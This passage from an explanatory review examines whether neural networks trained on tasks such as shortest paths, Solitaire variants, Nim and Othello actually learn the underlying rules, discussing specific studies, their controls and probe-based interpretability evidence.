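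The training method was also unusual, since language models normally learn from the correct previous text rather than from their own predicted probabilities. In a second experiment with ordinary training, Gray used calculations that chained two operations and withheld one pair of operations at a time. Average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73% on four withheld pairs that Gray examined closely. The networks had seen each operation in other pairs, so the experiment tested new combinations of familiar parts, much as SCAN does.

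### New maps and longer paths

Recovering one entry in a small table doesn't show that a network can apply a rule somewhere new or more times than it did in training. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in the same network and found that it had only one of them.

The task was to find a shortest path between two places on a grid with some connections blocked. Tong and colleagues first trained an eight-layer transformer on random walks over all the maps, so that it could learn which places were next to each other. They then fine-tuned it on shortest paths from one map with 2,000 places. They had it write each path as compass directions, because a list of place names would have been easier to memorise.

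On maps that it had not seen during fine-tuning, the network found a shortest path more than 90% of the time, as long as the path was no longer than those in training. This rules out memorised routes. But the network had already learned the layout of these maps from the random walks, so the test shows that it could apply what it knew about shortest paths to another familiar layout.

Training on many different questions helped the network answer questions about new maps. With the same number of training examples, it succeeded on 94% of these questions when each example had a different start and end, but on only 82% when it trained on fewer questions with 32 solutions each.

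Longer paths were much harder on both familiar and unfamiliar maps. One possible reason is that a long path gives a network more chances to make a mistake, which also made the multiplication results harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting each long path into two parts, both short enough to be within the training range, and asking for each part separately.

| | 21 to 30 moves | 31 to 40 moves |
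|---|---|---|
| Success on one part | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Success on both parts | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Success on the whole path | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Success on the whole path when both parts succeeded | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The network succeeded on 53% of the longest paths. It would have succeeded on about 80% if finding a long path were no harder than finding its two parts. Even when it could find both parts, it failed to find the whole path about 41% of the time, so accumulated errors explain only some of the decline.

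Tong and colleagues attribute the rest to "recursive instability", meaning that the network can't reliably keep applying what it has learned over a longer path. Another possibility is that the network can follow a long route but not plan one, since splitting the path gives it a correct midpoint that it would otherwise have to find.

When the researchers generated ten paths and kept the shortest, success rates rose but still declined with path length. Reinforcement learning kept accuracy stable over long training, but never did better than the best supervised network. Adding slightly longer paths to the training data worked. For paths of 30 moves, adding examples of 32 or 34 moves, equal to about 1% of the data, raised success to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 or 24 moves helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding paths of 80 moves made performance worse.

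So the network could learn to handle 30 moves, but the procedure it first learned didn't extend that far. By the definition used here, it hadn't learned the rule for shortest paths, even though a test on new maps alone would have suggested it had. The fix doesn't prove that the network has now learned the rule, either. It may only have raised the path length at which the network starts to fail, and checking this would require tests on still longer paths.

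### New rule sets

A model that succeeds on new maps and longer paths might still fail under different rules. For example, a model that had learned single-pile Nim perfectly for a limit of 7 might keep dividing by 8 after the limit changed to 6. To check for this, researchers can describe the rules in each question and test on rules that never appeared in training.

Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025), in *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned language models on some variants of Solitaire and tested them on others. Solitaire has simple rules and many variants, which they described in a formal language. They then generated questions about how each game would proceed, with a written explanation for every answer. Fine-tuning improved performance on both the training variants and the held-out ones, and they suggest that such training can improve a model's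 general understanding of rules.

A model that had only memorised the training games should not improve on new ones. But a model could also improve by learning to read the formal language or set out its answer, without understanding rules any better. A useful comparison would be a model trained on questions in the same format that don't require applying the rules, such as how many piles a game has. Improvement may also come from familiar rules, because a new Solitaire variant can share most of its rules with a training game. A stricter test would use pairs of games that differ in one rule and ask about a position where that rule changes the answer. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* also uses chess variants that were absent from training.

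### When a failure does not mean a missing rule

Researchers can also wrongly conclude from a low score on a designed split that a model lacks the rule. In the Nim example, the training ranges 0–99 and 200–299 contain no number with a 1 in the hundreds place. If each number is a single token, the token for 145 never appeared in training, so its weights are still close to their random starting values. The network would fail on 100–199 whatever it had learned about division.

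The researchers could fix this by adding an easier task that uses the missing numbers, such as saying which of 145 and 163 is larger. This would teach the network to read them without revealing their remainders. Tong and colleagues' random walks similarly made the network familiar with the test maps before it had to find paths on them. The walks were also much longer than the paths in the fine-tuning data, so it is less likely that the network failed on long paths merely because long sequences were new to it, an explanation Gray generally favours for such failures.

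The pattern of errors helps show why a network fails. A network that can't read 145 would probably give scattered answers and be right about one time in eight. A network that divides only the last two digits would always be off by 4. A network that had learned only the remainder after division by 4 would also make errors of exactly 4, but it would be right about half the time in both 100–199 and 200–299.

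A model can also score low because it answers in the wrong format. In Roy and colleagues' tests, a small model called BART-Base gave a valid label on only 1.3% of the problems with adjectives before fine-tuning and on 99.8% after. Most of its failures before fine-tuning therefore aren't evidence of how well it reasons logically. Researchers should report the share of valid answers separately from the share of correct ones.

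Claude Opus 4.1's drop from 93% to 65% is harder to interpret. The model may have relied on the meanings of the adjectives or had trouble with strings like "a#d}", which software tends to split into awkward tokens. Roy and colleagues noticed that language models took about twice as long on the random characters and suspect the tokens were the reason. A test with ordinary words assigned at random would remove the helpful meanings without making the text harder to process.

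Researchers can test whether length is the problem by making the input longer without making the calculation harder. With a limit of 7, only the last three digits of the pile size matter, so the winning move from 5000045 is the same as from 45. If a model fails on the longer number, they can ask it to copy the last three digits. If it can't, it has trouble reading long numbers. If it can, and it also finds the right move for any pile below 1,000, then it hasn't learned that the other digits are irrelevant, which is part of the rule.

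Limited numerical precision can cause similar failures. Many networks store intermediate results in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Suppose a network checks whether a light switch is on by averaging 1,000 inputs, with 1 for "toggle" and 0 for "do nothing". The averages for 500 and 501 toggles are 0.500 and 0.501, and bfloat16 stores both as 0.5. Even if its method was otherwise correct, the network would then give the same answer in both cases, although the extra toggle flips the switch.

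Researchers can test for this by running the same trained weights with 32-bit arithmetic. If accuracy recovers, the network had learned a working procedure that the original number format was too imprecise to carry out. If it doesn't, precision could still have affected what the network learned, so they would also need to repeat the training at 32 bits.

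## What do networks learn when they are trained on Nim?

Single-pile Nim is a division problem, and a network can learn to divide in stages, each of which improves its answers. Nim with several piles depends on the nim-sum, and a network can take nearly all of the piles into account and still do no better than guessing. This difference helps explain why researchers have had different results with the two versions.

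### Plateaus on the way to the residue

*Installing and Obstructing Heuristics* (Villani, Daniels and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies how models learn Nim from questions in natural language. The abstract reports that performance can stop improving for a while when the model reaches a coarse heuristic, and that a curriculum (a planned order of training examples) can implant such a heuristic or get the model past it. It gives no model names, limits or accuracies, so the figures below are worked illustrations, not the paper's results.

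Suppose a player can take at most 7 objects per turn. The winning move is then the remainder when the pile size is divided by 8, with 0 meaning that there is no winning move. A network that has learned only the remainder after division by 4 can narrow the answer to one of four pairs: 0 or 4, 1 or 5, 2 or 6, and 3 or 7. These pairs are called *cosets* because each is the pair {0, 4} shifted by a fixed amount, and {0, 4} is closed under addition modulo 8 (4 + 4 = 8, which leaves remainder 0). Villani and colleagues identify the coarse heuristics for Nim with groupings of this kind.

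In general, if the rule uses the residue mod M and the network has learned only the residue mod d, where d is a smaller divisor of M, then M/d residues mod M are still possible. If all residues mod M are equally common, guessing among the possible ones gives an accuracy of d/M.

| Limit | Rule divides by | Blind guessing | Accuracy of the coarse heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 12.5% | 25% (odd or even), 50% (residue after division by 4) |
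| 5 | 6 | 16.7% | 33% (odd or even), 50% (residue after division by 3) |
| 11 | 12 | 8.3% | 17%, 25%, 33%, 50% (residues for 2, 3, 4 and 6) |
| 6 | 7 | 14.3% | None |

The percentages for a limit of 7 are slightly lower than those given earlier for the same heuristics because this test includes lost positions, which adds an eighth possible answer.

A prime number such as 7 has no smaller divisors except 1, so you wouldn't expect a network to learn one of these heuristics first. Knowing whether a pile is odd or even doesn't help determine its remainder after division by 7, because 3 is odd and 10 is even, yet both leave a remainder of 3. Networks can still learn to calculate with primes, as the modular-addition network did with 113.

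Decimal notation probably affects which heuristic a network learns first. The last digit shows whether a pile is odd or even, the last two give the remainder after division by 4, and the last three give the remainder after division by 8. When the rule divides by 8, a network that reads digits therefore has an obvious way to improve from 12.5% accuracy to 25%, 50% and then 100%. When the rule divides by 6, the last digit still shows whether the pile is odd or even, but the remainder after division by 3 depends on every digit. A network that learned to tell odd from even first would plateau at 33%. Learning the remainder after division by 3 would then bring it to 100%, so it might never plateau at 50%.

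### Reading a plateau

A network could also score 50% by learning the exact answer for three-sevenths of the piles and guessing blindly on the rest. The loss and the errors would distinguish this from the coarse heuristic:

| What the network does | Accuracy | Loss | Errors that are off by exactly 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the residue after division by 4 and splits its confidence between two candidates | 50% | 0.69 | All |
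| Knows 3/7 of the piles and guesses evenly among eight answers on the others | 50% | 1.19 | One in seven |

It also helps to break accuracy down by the correct answer. A network with the coarse heuristic might always pick the smaller candidate. It would still average 50%, but it would be right on every pile with residue 0 to 3 and wrong on every pile with residue 4 to 7.

Researchers could teach a network this heuristic by first training it only on piles that leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 3 when divided by 8, such as 40 to 43 and 48 to 51. For those piles, the remainder when divided by 4 is always the right answer, so the network can succeed without learning anything more. Once the other piles were added, it would get about half of all answers right. This method plants a shortcut through the choice of examples, without adding a name or any other cue to the question.

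Researchers could block the heuristic by starting training with piles that leave a remainder of 1 or 5. Dividing by 4 gives the same remainder for all of these piles, so a network can lower its loss only by learning the distinction that the heuristic misses. But removing a coarse heuristic might leave the network with no easy way to start learning, as happened when Zhao and colleagues left the thousands digit out of the training signal for addition. Researchers would therefore need to measure separately whether a model gets past the heuristic and whether it learns the rule.

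### From one pile to several

*NIM/Deep Learning* (Friedman, 2017) includes a letter in which Schulman suggested trying the latest learning algorithms on the full game of Nim to check whether they converge to a solution.

Some later attempts used language models. *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) describes training BERT on Nim games between a rule-based expert and a player that moved at random. With three piles of at most 10 objects, the game had 1,331 positions. A large enough training set could include nearly all of them, so good play would not have shown whether BERT had learned a rule or memorized a move for each position.

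*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) pretrained transformers on cellular automata, froze their internal weights, and trained only the input and output layers to predict the best move in Nim. Most of these models predicted no more than 20% of the moves correctly, though models pretrained on more complex automata tended to do better. Because the internal weights couldn't change, the result is weak evidence of what a transformer could learn if Nim were its main training task. By contrast, the frontier models of 2026 play Nim almost perfectly, according to *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026).

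### Learning by self-play

Except for Schulman's suggestion, all of these approaches used training data that already contained expert moves. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) tested whether a network could discover the strategy by playing against itself.

The networks were trained with the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. The network has two outputs for each position. The *policy* gives a probability for each move, and the *value* predicts who will win. A search program explores the moves the policy favours and uses the value to judge the positions it reaches. Training then shifts the policy towards the moves the search explored most, and the value towards the results of the games. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

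Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. Riis later used the terms weak and strong mastery for nearly the same distinction. Zhou and Riis give the example of a game that starts with one pile of 2 and a hundred piles of 1. The first player wins by taking the whole pile of 2, after which every move removes a pile of 1 and neither player has a real choice. A champion moving first therefore needs to memorise only the opening move, but an expert must also know how the best move depends on whether the number of piles of 1 is odd or even. For example, play can reach a position where 57 piles of 1 remain beside the pile of 2.

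The main experiments used boards of five, six and seven piles. The five-pile board started with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects, the six-pile board added a pile of 11, and the seven-pile board added a further pile of 13. The network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and its input had a 1 for each object still on the board and a 0 for each object removed.

| | 5 piles | 6 piles | 7 piles |
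|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move in the search | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Strength against earlier versions of itself | Rose quickly | Rose slowly | Flat after about 420 rounds |
| Policy's favourite move | Much better than a random policy | Smaller advantage | Nearly the same as a random policy |
| Value: accuracy on won or lost | 90% | Over 60% | About 50% |
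| Accuracy of always answering "won" | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

The last row comes from counting the lost positions (those with a nim-sum of 0), not from the study. On the five-pile board, the piles that began with 1, 3 and 5 objects can have any size. If the pile that began with 9 now has 7 or fewer, exactly one size of the pile that began with 7 gives a nim-sum of 0. If the pile that began with 9 still has 8 or 9, no size does. That makes 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 lost positions out of 3,840, or 10%.

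Zhou and Riis tested the value network on every position of the smallest board. If they counted each position equally, its 90% accuracy was no better than always answering "won", so it isn't evidence that the network could recognise a lost position. The policy result is better evidence of learning on that board, because a network can't find winning moves by giving the same answer every time.

On the largest board, a score of 50% is much worse than always answering "won", assuming the 10,000 random test positions were not balanced between won and lost. The score makes sense given the network's training. The two players take turns, so about half of the positions in each game are labelled "won" and half "lost", and a network that learned nothing from the piles would have no reason to favour either label. Whether or not the test positions were balanced, the network showed almost no ability to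 tell won positions from lost ones.

### A good opening and a bad reply

The gap between champion and expert is clearer in individual positions. At the start of the five-pile game, the policy gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, taking all 9 objects from the largest pile. If the first player instead takes 2 from the pile of 7, leaving piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the winning reply is to take 7 from the pile of 9, but the policy gave 97.4% to taking 8.

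A long search did not correct this mistake. It tried the winning move in only about nine of more than 4 million simulations (0.00021%). The value network correctly evaluated taking 8 as a losing move, but this did not steer the search to the right one. The position is only one move from the start, yet the network would never reach it when moving first and playing its own opening.

The search did recover in one position with six piles, where the policy gave the most probable wrong move only 47.4%. The winning move received 53.7% of the simulations after 65,536 had been run and 99.1% after about 4 million. At the start of the game with seven piles, the policy spread its probability almost evenly, and the value network rated every move close to a draw. Zhou and Riis report that the search missed all three winning moves after 4 million simulations. One of the moves they list is wrong, since the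 nim-sum shows that the winning move in the pile of 9 is to take 3, not 7. The other two are right, and they received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the simulations.

These ratings are also a weak test of whether a network is a champion, because they compare it only with its own earlier versions. A network can keep beating those without playing well enough to beat a perfect opponent.

### Is parity to blame?

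Zhou and Riis attribute the failures to *parity*, or whether a list of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each column of the nim-sum is a parity calculation across all the piles. They ran two controls on the five-pile board to check whether self-play was the problem.

In one control, tables with a separate entry for every position replaced the network, and the rest of the training stayed the same. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, and the policy table's moves were right about twice as often as the policy network's. So on this board, self-play produced enough good examples to learn from, and the network failed to make full use of them. But a table only stores answers for the positions it visits, so it wouldn't help with the rest, which would be a serious problem on a board with 645,120 positions.

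The value table's final accuracy was close to the value network's, which Zhou and Riis take as a sign that values are easier to generalise than moves. But "won" is so often the right answer on this board that the comparison may not show this.

The other control used a *partisan* version of the game, in which player 1 can take objects only from the piles that start with 1, 5 and 9, and player 2 only from those that start with 3 and 7. A player with nothing left to take loses, so each player should take one object at a time to make the supply last. The player with more objects then wins, or the one who moves second if they have the same number. The nim-sum no longer matters. Within ten rounds of training, the same network learned to take one object. With the piles at 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2, it gave a combined probability of 93% to player 1's three one-object moves, and at least 83% to player 2's.

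This shows that the program and its board representation could support learning. It doesn't isolate parity, because the best move in the partisan game is always to take one. A network could play perfectly using only which piles were empty and whose turn it was. A closer control would use a game whose best move depends on the sizes of several piles but not on parity.

### Why part of a parity calculation is no help

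The parity of a list of binary digits is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so it depends on every digit. If you know all the digits except one, and that one is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the parity is still equally likely to be odd or even. Parity in this sense is easy to confuse with whether a single number is odd, which depends only on the number's last digit.

The table compares one column of a nim-sum for three piles with the remainder when a three-digit pile is divided by 8. For each, it gives the lowest average loss a network can reach using only some of the digits, when all inputs are equally common. For the remainder, the network uses the digits from right to left.

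| Digits used | Parity of three binary digits | Residue after division by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| One | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Two | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Each extra digit of the pile size that the network uses lowers the loss by the same amount, so training tends to favour a coarse heuristic and then improve on it. The loss for parity, however, doesn't fall until the network uses every digit. With 20 piles, a network could combine 19 of them correctly without lowering its loss. It can learn the columns of the nim-sum one at a time, and each correct column helps it choose a move, but learning only part of a column doesn't help.

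If you cover one pile in Nim and its size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, you can't infer anything about the nim-sum from the visible piles. Zhou and Riis contrast this with chess and Go, where someone who sees part of the board can usually make a better guess about who is winning.

Their own boards are less extreme because not all combinations are possible. With five piles, only the largest can contain an 8 in binary, so the position is won whenever that pile has 8 or 9 objects. A network could learn that pattern without computing any parity, which may partly explain why smaller boards were easier.

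Wrong training labels make parity even harder to learn. Self-play labels a position by the result of the game, so a winning position is labeled "lost" if the player later makes a mistake and loses. Both players make many mistakes early in training. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier work, in which parity learning did no better than guessing on binary strings of moderate length when a modest share of the labels were wrong.

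A network can still compute the nim-sum of three piles, as Garrido Merchán showed by choosing the weights. Liu and colleagues' recurrent networks also solved a parity problem, the light-switch problem. But they received the correct state as a training signal, while Zhou and Riis's LSTM had to learn from the results of its own games.

Riis proves a limit for a narrower class of networks, in which each unit switches on once it has a fixed amount of evidence, however many inputs it receives. A small set of inputs is therefore always enough to switch a unit on, and you can rewrite the unit as a list of small patterns to check for. By a classical theorem, a fixed number of layers of such checks can't compute the parity of an arbitrarily long input unless the number of units grows faster than any polynomial. Finding the winning move with one pile of 2 and many piles of 1 requires computing parity,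 so these networks can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. Ordinary networks can have units that need more evidence as the number of inputs grows. Riis says that the theorem doesn't apply to them, so it can't explain why the LSTM failed on seven piles.

### Repairing the position instead of calculating it

Riis also tested a way to avoid the calculation, by showing the network the previous position as well as the current one.

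Suppose you have just left your opponent piles of 3, 5 and 6, whose nim-sum is 0. Your opponent reduces the 5 to 4. In binary, 5 is 101 and 4 is 100, so the move changed only the last digit. You can restore the nim-sum to 0 by making the same change to another pile, such as reducing 3 (011) to 2 (010), which leaves 2, 4 and 6. You only have to find the pile that changed and match the change, without adding up any columns. Even with 20 piles, you can work out the change from that one pile.

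Riis trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on this task, using 20 piles of 0 to 15 objects. To generate each of a million examples, a program started from a random winning position, made a winning move to reach a nim-sum of 0, made a random move for the opponent, and listed every winning reply. One network received only the current position, while the other also received the position before the opponent's move.

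| Passes through the training data | Accuracy with both positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% |
| 23 | 53.8% |
| 45 | 87.6% |
| 67 | 98.9% |
| 178 | 99.998% |

The network given only the current position scored at most 8.1% at each of the ten points where Riis saved it. Guessing at random among the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums would be right 6.7% of the time.

The better network's accuracy stayed near 54% for a while before improving. Riis checked the 46,206 mistakes it made on the 100,000 test positions at pass 23. In all but two, the network had chosen a change that was right in the three higher binary digits and wrong only in the lowest. For example, it might have chosen 7 when the right change was 6. At pass 45, all 12,437 remaining errors were of this kind.

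This looks like a coarse heuristic, but the network worked from the high digits down, whereas a network that divides by 8 would more naturally start from the last digit. If all 15 nonzero changes were equally common, knowing the three higher digits and guessing the lowest would give an accuracy of 8/15, or 53.3%. The match is close, but Riis warns against reading too much into it, because the test changes may not be equally common and the network may not have been guessing. The experiment was run only once, so nobody knows how often this plateau appears.

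### Rule or shortcut?

Matching the opponent's change works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of 0. Otherwise it restores the previous nim-sum. For example, piles of 3, 4 and 5 have a nim-sum of 2. If your opponent reduces the 4 to 2, you face 3, 2 and 5, and matching the change returns the nim-sum to 2.

| Method | Move | Piles left | Nim-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the nim-sum | Take 4 from the pile of 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 0 |
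| Match the opponent's change | Take 2 from the pile of 5 | 3, 2, 3 | 2 |

By the definitions used here, matching is a rule if the task is only to answer an opponent who has just moved from a nim-sum of 0, but a shortcut if the task is to find a winning move in any won position. A player who relies on matching can keep a winning position but may not find the first winning move, because the opponent has not yet made a change to match.

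Every example in Riis's training and test data came after a nim-sum of 0, so the near-perfect score doesn't show which method the network learned. The failure of the network that saw only the current position makes matching much more likely. If the better network had simply computed the nim-sum of the current piles, the previous position would have been unnecessary. (It also had 20,480 more weights because of the larger input, but that seems unlikely to account for the difference between 8% and nearly 100%.)

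Researchers could settle the question more directly with a conflict test, giving the trained network pairs of positions like the one above, with 20 piles, and counting how often it matches the change instead of playing the winning move. Riis describes the result as restoration under a promise about the previous position, and doesn't claim that the network can play from any position.

### Perfect verdicts from imperfect parts

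In the other experiment, Riis recovered the nim-sum from the current position alone by having a program play out simple games. If both players always take one object, the number of moves equals the number of objects. The first player makes the last move and wins if that number is odd, so the lowest binary digit of the nim-sum can be read from who wins.

Other ways of playing reveal the higher digits. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, if both players take 2 from a pile whenever they can and otherwise take 1, the piles last 2, 2 and 3 moves. That makes 7 moves, so the first player wins. If they always take 1, the game lasts 12 moves and the second player wins. The winners differ, so the 2s digit of the nim-sum is 1. If they take 4 whenever they can and otherwise take 1, the game lasts 6 moves. The second player wins, as when they always take 1, so the 4s digit is 0. Together the digits are 010, or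 2, the correct nim-sum.

Riis trained a network to imitate four of these ways of playing, for 20 piles of up to 15 objects. A separate program ran the games one after another and declared the position won as soon as the first player won any of them. On 2,000 test positions, half of which were lost, the program classified every one correctly. With only the game in which players take one object, it scored 76.8%, because it then missed every won position whose nim-sum is even.

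The program made many errors despite its perfect score. When Riis checked the four games separately, two always had the right winner, but the other two had the wrong winner on about 26% of the positions. These errors must all have been on won positions, because the program called every lost position correctly, which requires all four games to be right. On a won position, one correct win for the first player was enough to give the right verdict, regardless of the other games. To choose a winning move, the program would need the whole nim-sum, so the same errors could lead it to the wrong move.

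## Do models trained on Othello moves learn the rules of Othello?

The best-known experiments on the board game Othello test whether a network trained only on lists of moves can identify legal moves, whereas the Nim experiments tested whether a network could find winning ones.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a row, column or diagonal between itself and another disc of the player's colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. Whether a move is legal depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times and aren't included in a list of moves.

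In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to C5, or even that there is a board. On new games, the network's most probable next move was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% for an untrained copy.

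The network had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, a network trained on the rest still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. (Some boards in the test may have been familiar, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.)

Checking only whether a model's most probable move is legal is a lenient test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

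*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used a harder test, in which Othello-GPT generated 1,000 complete games by drawing each move at random according to its probabilities. In 885 games, every move was legal. An error rate of 0.01% on each of the 58 generated moves would have produced about 994 such games, so the actual rate was closer to 0.2%. The network gives illegal moves a small amount of probability, which a test of only its most probable move mostly misses. By the definition used here, the network has not learned the exact rule, but it comes very close.

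### Looking for a board inside the network

To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activations. Each probe had to say whether a particular square was black, white or empty. A linear probe adds up the activations with different weights for each label and picks the label with the highest total. A two-layer probe can combine the activations in more complicated ways first. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate at any layer:

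| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on championship games | Network trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important comparison because even its activations contain some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might use this to compute the board itself. The two-layer probe could not do so from the untrained network's activations, which suggests that the trained network had done most of the computation.

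*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe works if it labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Cao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.4% with such a probe. The earlier labels were harder because a black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. Converting between the two sets of labels means combining the disc's colour with whose turn it is, which is a parity calculation that a weighted sum can't do. So a probe can fail because researchers chose the wrong labels, even when the network contains the information.

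A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it decodes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also warn in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that probes can pick up accidental correlations.

### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its board by changing it:

1. They gave the network part of a game and used the probes to read the board from its activations.
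2. They chose one square, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe read it as black.
3. They ran the next layer and repeated the adjustment there, and so on to the last layer, because information from before the change partly restored the original disc.
4. They compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't. Without the adjustment, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the possible boards and 2.59 on the impossible ones, measured against the legal moves on the altered boards. With it, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. They checked as many predictions as there were legal moves, so each illegal prediction counted as two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaced. With the adjustment, therefore,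 at most 6% of the possible boards and 3% of the impossible ones led to any mistake.

The impossible boards are especially good evidence because no list of moves leads to them, so the network couldn't have learned the right answers by associating lists with next moves. They also work much like a conflict test, since the legal moves on the altered board differ from those implied by the moves played so far. The network's predictions almost always matched the altered board.

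Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that just adding a vector to the activations can produce the same kind of change. But neither experiment shows how the network computes the board state or derives the legal moves from it.

### Do other language models do the same?

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The table gives the range of error rates on random games for versions without previous language training:

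| Training games | Illegal next moves | Errors when generating two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36–74% | 71–88% |
| 20,000 | 24–38% | 63–77% |
| 200,000 | 14–21% | 44–49% |
| 2 million | 8–16% | 26–36% |
| Over 20 million | Under 0.1% | 3–6% |

All seven models eventually became very accurate, so the original result doesn't depend on one model design. But they needed a very large number of games, and pretraining on language often made them worse.

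The errors on two moves are surprisingly high. If a model's first move is legal, its second is just another next move, so two steps that each have an error rate below 0.1% should produce a combined rate far below 3%. The models might be less reliable in positions they create themselves, but the complete games generated by Othello-GPT are evidence against this, because the network made an illegal move only about once in 500. The two-move test may have differed from ordinary play in some other way.

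Yuan and Søgaard also tried to avoid the weaknesses of probes by comparing the models' activations directly. They learned a linear transformation from one model's activations to another's, then measured how closely the transformed activations matched the second model's. On random games with matched training pairs, the average similarity was between 74% and 93%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probe results.

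That conclusion seems too strong, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Models can evidently have similar activations without having learned the rules. Some of the similarity could come from simpler information, such as how many moves have been played.

### A bag of heuristics

An internal board could still be the product of many small shortcuts. In 2024, Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", the same term that Nikankin and colleagues used for arithmetic. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one of these heuristics, which Lin and colleagues found in a single neuron:

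*If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player.*

The heuristic is often correct, because a disc on A4 can trap the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But if A4 was legal only because it trapped discs along a diagonal, nothing in the row would change colour, and the heuristic could give the wrong owner for B4 or C4. The network can still get the board right if other heuristics outweigh this one.

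Singh and colleagues searched for rule-like neurons automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each series had at most four questions, which covered the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. You can rewrite each tree as a list of patterns, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", any of which activates the neuron.

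They then tested whether the neurons did what the trees suggested. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that responded to the first. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when the first pattern made it legal, compared with 3.1 points when the second did.

The difference was clearer away from the centre of the board, where the move lost more than 99% of its original probability in 7.7% of cases with the first pattern and 0.8% with the second. So the neurons help detect particular patterns. But the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms must contribute.

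### When do local checks amount to a rule?

One reply to the heuristics account is that a parallel algorithm can look like a collection of unrelated checks. A short loop can find legal moves by starting at each empty square, looking in all eight directions, and checking for one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. On an 8 × 8 board, this loop covers 960 patterns for the 60 playable squares. A network could check all 960 at once with different neurons. Someone who examined the neurons one by one would see only local patterns, even though the whole network would give the same answers as the loop.

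A complete set of correct checks would count as a rule, as would a complete table of tic-tac-toe positions. Researchers can test whether any of the 960 patterns are missing or wrong, and that would matter more than whether the network stores them as one general procedure.

The reply is less convincing for the earlier step of working out who owns each disc, because the A4 heuristic is sometimes wrong and so isn't one case of a correct general rule.

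A network of this kind may have to use approximations. A conventional program would update the board after every move. In a transformer, the finished board for one move is available only in the later layers, too late for the early layers to use when processing the next move. The network therefore has to work out the result of up to 60 moves in eight layers. Liu and colleagues' merging method for automata would be impractical because it tracks what happens from every possible state, and Othello has far too many possible boards.

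If the network relies on approximations, its mistakes should cluster in positions where several approximations fail at once. Such positions may be rare in random games, but researchers could build a conflict test from them.

### Does the same board lead to the same moves?

Vafa and colleagues tested for a coherent board without examining the network's activations. If two openings lead to the same board with the same player to move, the legal continuations are identical, so a network that has learned the rules should allow the same ones after both openings. The researchers call this *compression*. If two openings lead to different boards, the network should allow different continuations, which they call *distinction*.

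Looking one move ahead isn't enough to test distinction, because two different boards can have the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore look for the shortest sequences that are legal from one board but not from the other. They call the set of these sequences the *boundary*, and use it to define two scores:

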